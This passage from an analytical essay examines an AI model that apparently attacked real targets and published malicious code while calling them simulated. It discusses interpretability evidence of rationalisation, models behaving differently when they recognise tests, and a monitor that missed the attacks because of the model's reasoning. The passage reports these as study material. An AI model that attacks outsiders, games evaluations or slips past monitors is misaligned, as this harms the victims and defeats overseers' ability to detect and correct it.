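
### What the activations and the training added

The mistake reading and the recklessness reading differ over whether Mythos 5 registered that its targets were real, and looking inside the model might answer that question. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into a description in ordinary English. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, or 19%, the tool's description indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing to that effect.

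The same tool reported repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. One description was "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may just summarise the text. These tools can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not fully match its internal state, which slightly favours recklessness over an honest mistake.

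The evidence argument gives special importance to internal evidence, but here it was the least conclusive kind. Anthropic's researchers say they trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because they have more experience interpreting them. The study also did not try to list all of the model's goals. It looked for signs of reality, doubt and rationalisation, and could easily have missed something else.

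Many of the model's training tasks took place in simulations, which may have taught it to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure. Anthropic had also developed impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. A later comparison rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. The final version averaged about 4.1, and a version with more such training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. This suggests that the recklessness was at least partly a habit that training had failed to correct.

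The evidence best fits the view that Mythos 5 pursued its task recklessly and found reasons to dismiss the objections. That would make it a poor example of full autonomy, which requires a system to reconsider its goals in light of evidence, because Mythos 5 kept to the goal it had been given despite having plenty of reason to reconsider it.

### How far the evidence argument gets

The evidence argument can now be set out in full:

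1. Whether a system has full autonomy depends on what guides its behaviour, and in particular on whether it forms and revises its own goals.
2. The same behaviour can come from different internal causes.
3. People cannot yet read those causes reliably in large models.
4. Nobody can therefore know whether such a system has full autonomy.

The second premise is true of a single run, since publishing the malicious package is compatible with all three readings. But the replays showed what Mythos 5 did under many conditions, and the three readings do not fit all of those results equally well. Investigators made progress without a complete account of the network, so the conclusion is too strong unless "know" means certainty.

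A behaviourist would go further and reject the search for a hidden cause, because on this view having a goal just means being disposed to act in certain ways across a wide range of circumstances. A chemist can establish that salt is soluble by putting it in water, without knowing anything about ions. Similarly, suppose a model would drop an attack whenever someone released it from the task, and would never seek outside access for any other purpose. The behaviourist would say there is no further fact about whether it "really" wanted that access. Dennett's way of describing a chess program by its goals is similar in spirit. On this view, opacity would in principle be no obstacle to judging what a model was trying to do, because replays measure its dispositions directly.

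This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a circuit diagram could reveal a goal, but it works less well for deciding whether the goal is the model's own. Two models could have identical dispositions today, one because its developers trained it to seek a particular outcome and the other because it arrived at that aim for itself. We could not tell them apart by their present behaviour. A behaviourist could look at the training records instead, without reading the network, but those records are hard to interpret for the same reasons that make networks training-opaque.

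Nobody can test a model's disposition in every circumstance, and the untested circumstances may differ from the tested ones in a way the model can detect.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell when people are testing its conduct may behave better during the test than afterwards. Suppose that a model attacks in 30% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see

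observed attack rate = 30% × (1 − 0.9) = 3%

Another model that attacks in 3% of all cases, whether or not it recognises a test, would get the same result. In real use, the first model would attack ten times as often as this one.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises that offered an opportunity to attack an outsider. Among the Claude models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much came from the models being better at recognising the test.

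Recognising a simulation can have the opposite effect, because a model may attack more freely if it concludes that no real people are involved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and in 89% it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's simulated exercises had the same problem. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they had said the environment was fake. Tests can therefore underestimate or overestimate harmful behaviour, depending on what the model recognises.

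Dismissing the bad results for that reason would be unwise, because models also sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 did during the real break-ins. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that this kind of reasoning occurred in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

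A behaviourist can point out that behaving differently in tests is itself a disposition, but a test that the model recognises cannot measure that disposition. Behaviourists may be right about what a goal is, but people could still be unable to find out which goals a model has. Better-disguised tests and records of real use would help. So would a reliable way to detect from a model's activations that it has recognised a test without saying so, which would require researchers to interpret only part of the network.

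### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

People have to decide whether a model is safe to use before these questions are settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

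Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in October for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

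The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages from the review, although it removed none. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The Mythos 5 break-in is a separate reason to doubt monitoring. Anthropic tested whether the program that checks its models' records after the fact would have detected the incident. The program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the program flagged about 50%.

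METR's verdict shows that people can judge how dangerous a system is without first settling what it is trying to do. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its goals. This reasoning is a sensible basis for judging the models of mid-2026, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable. By the time the review came out, METR had also agreed to investigate the four break-ins with much wider access, including to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
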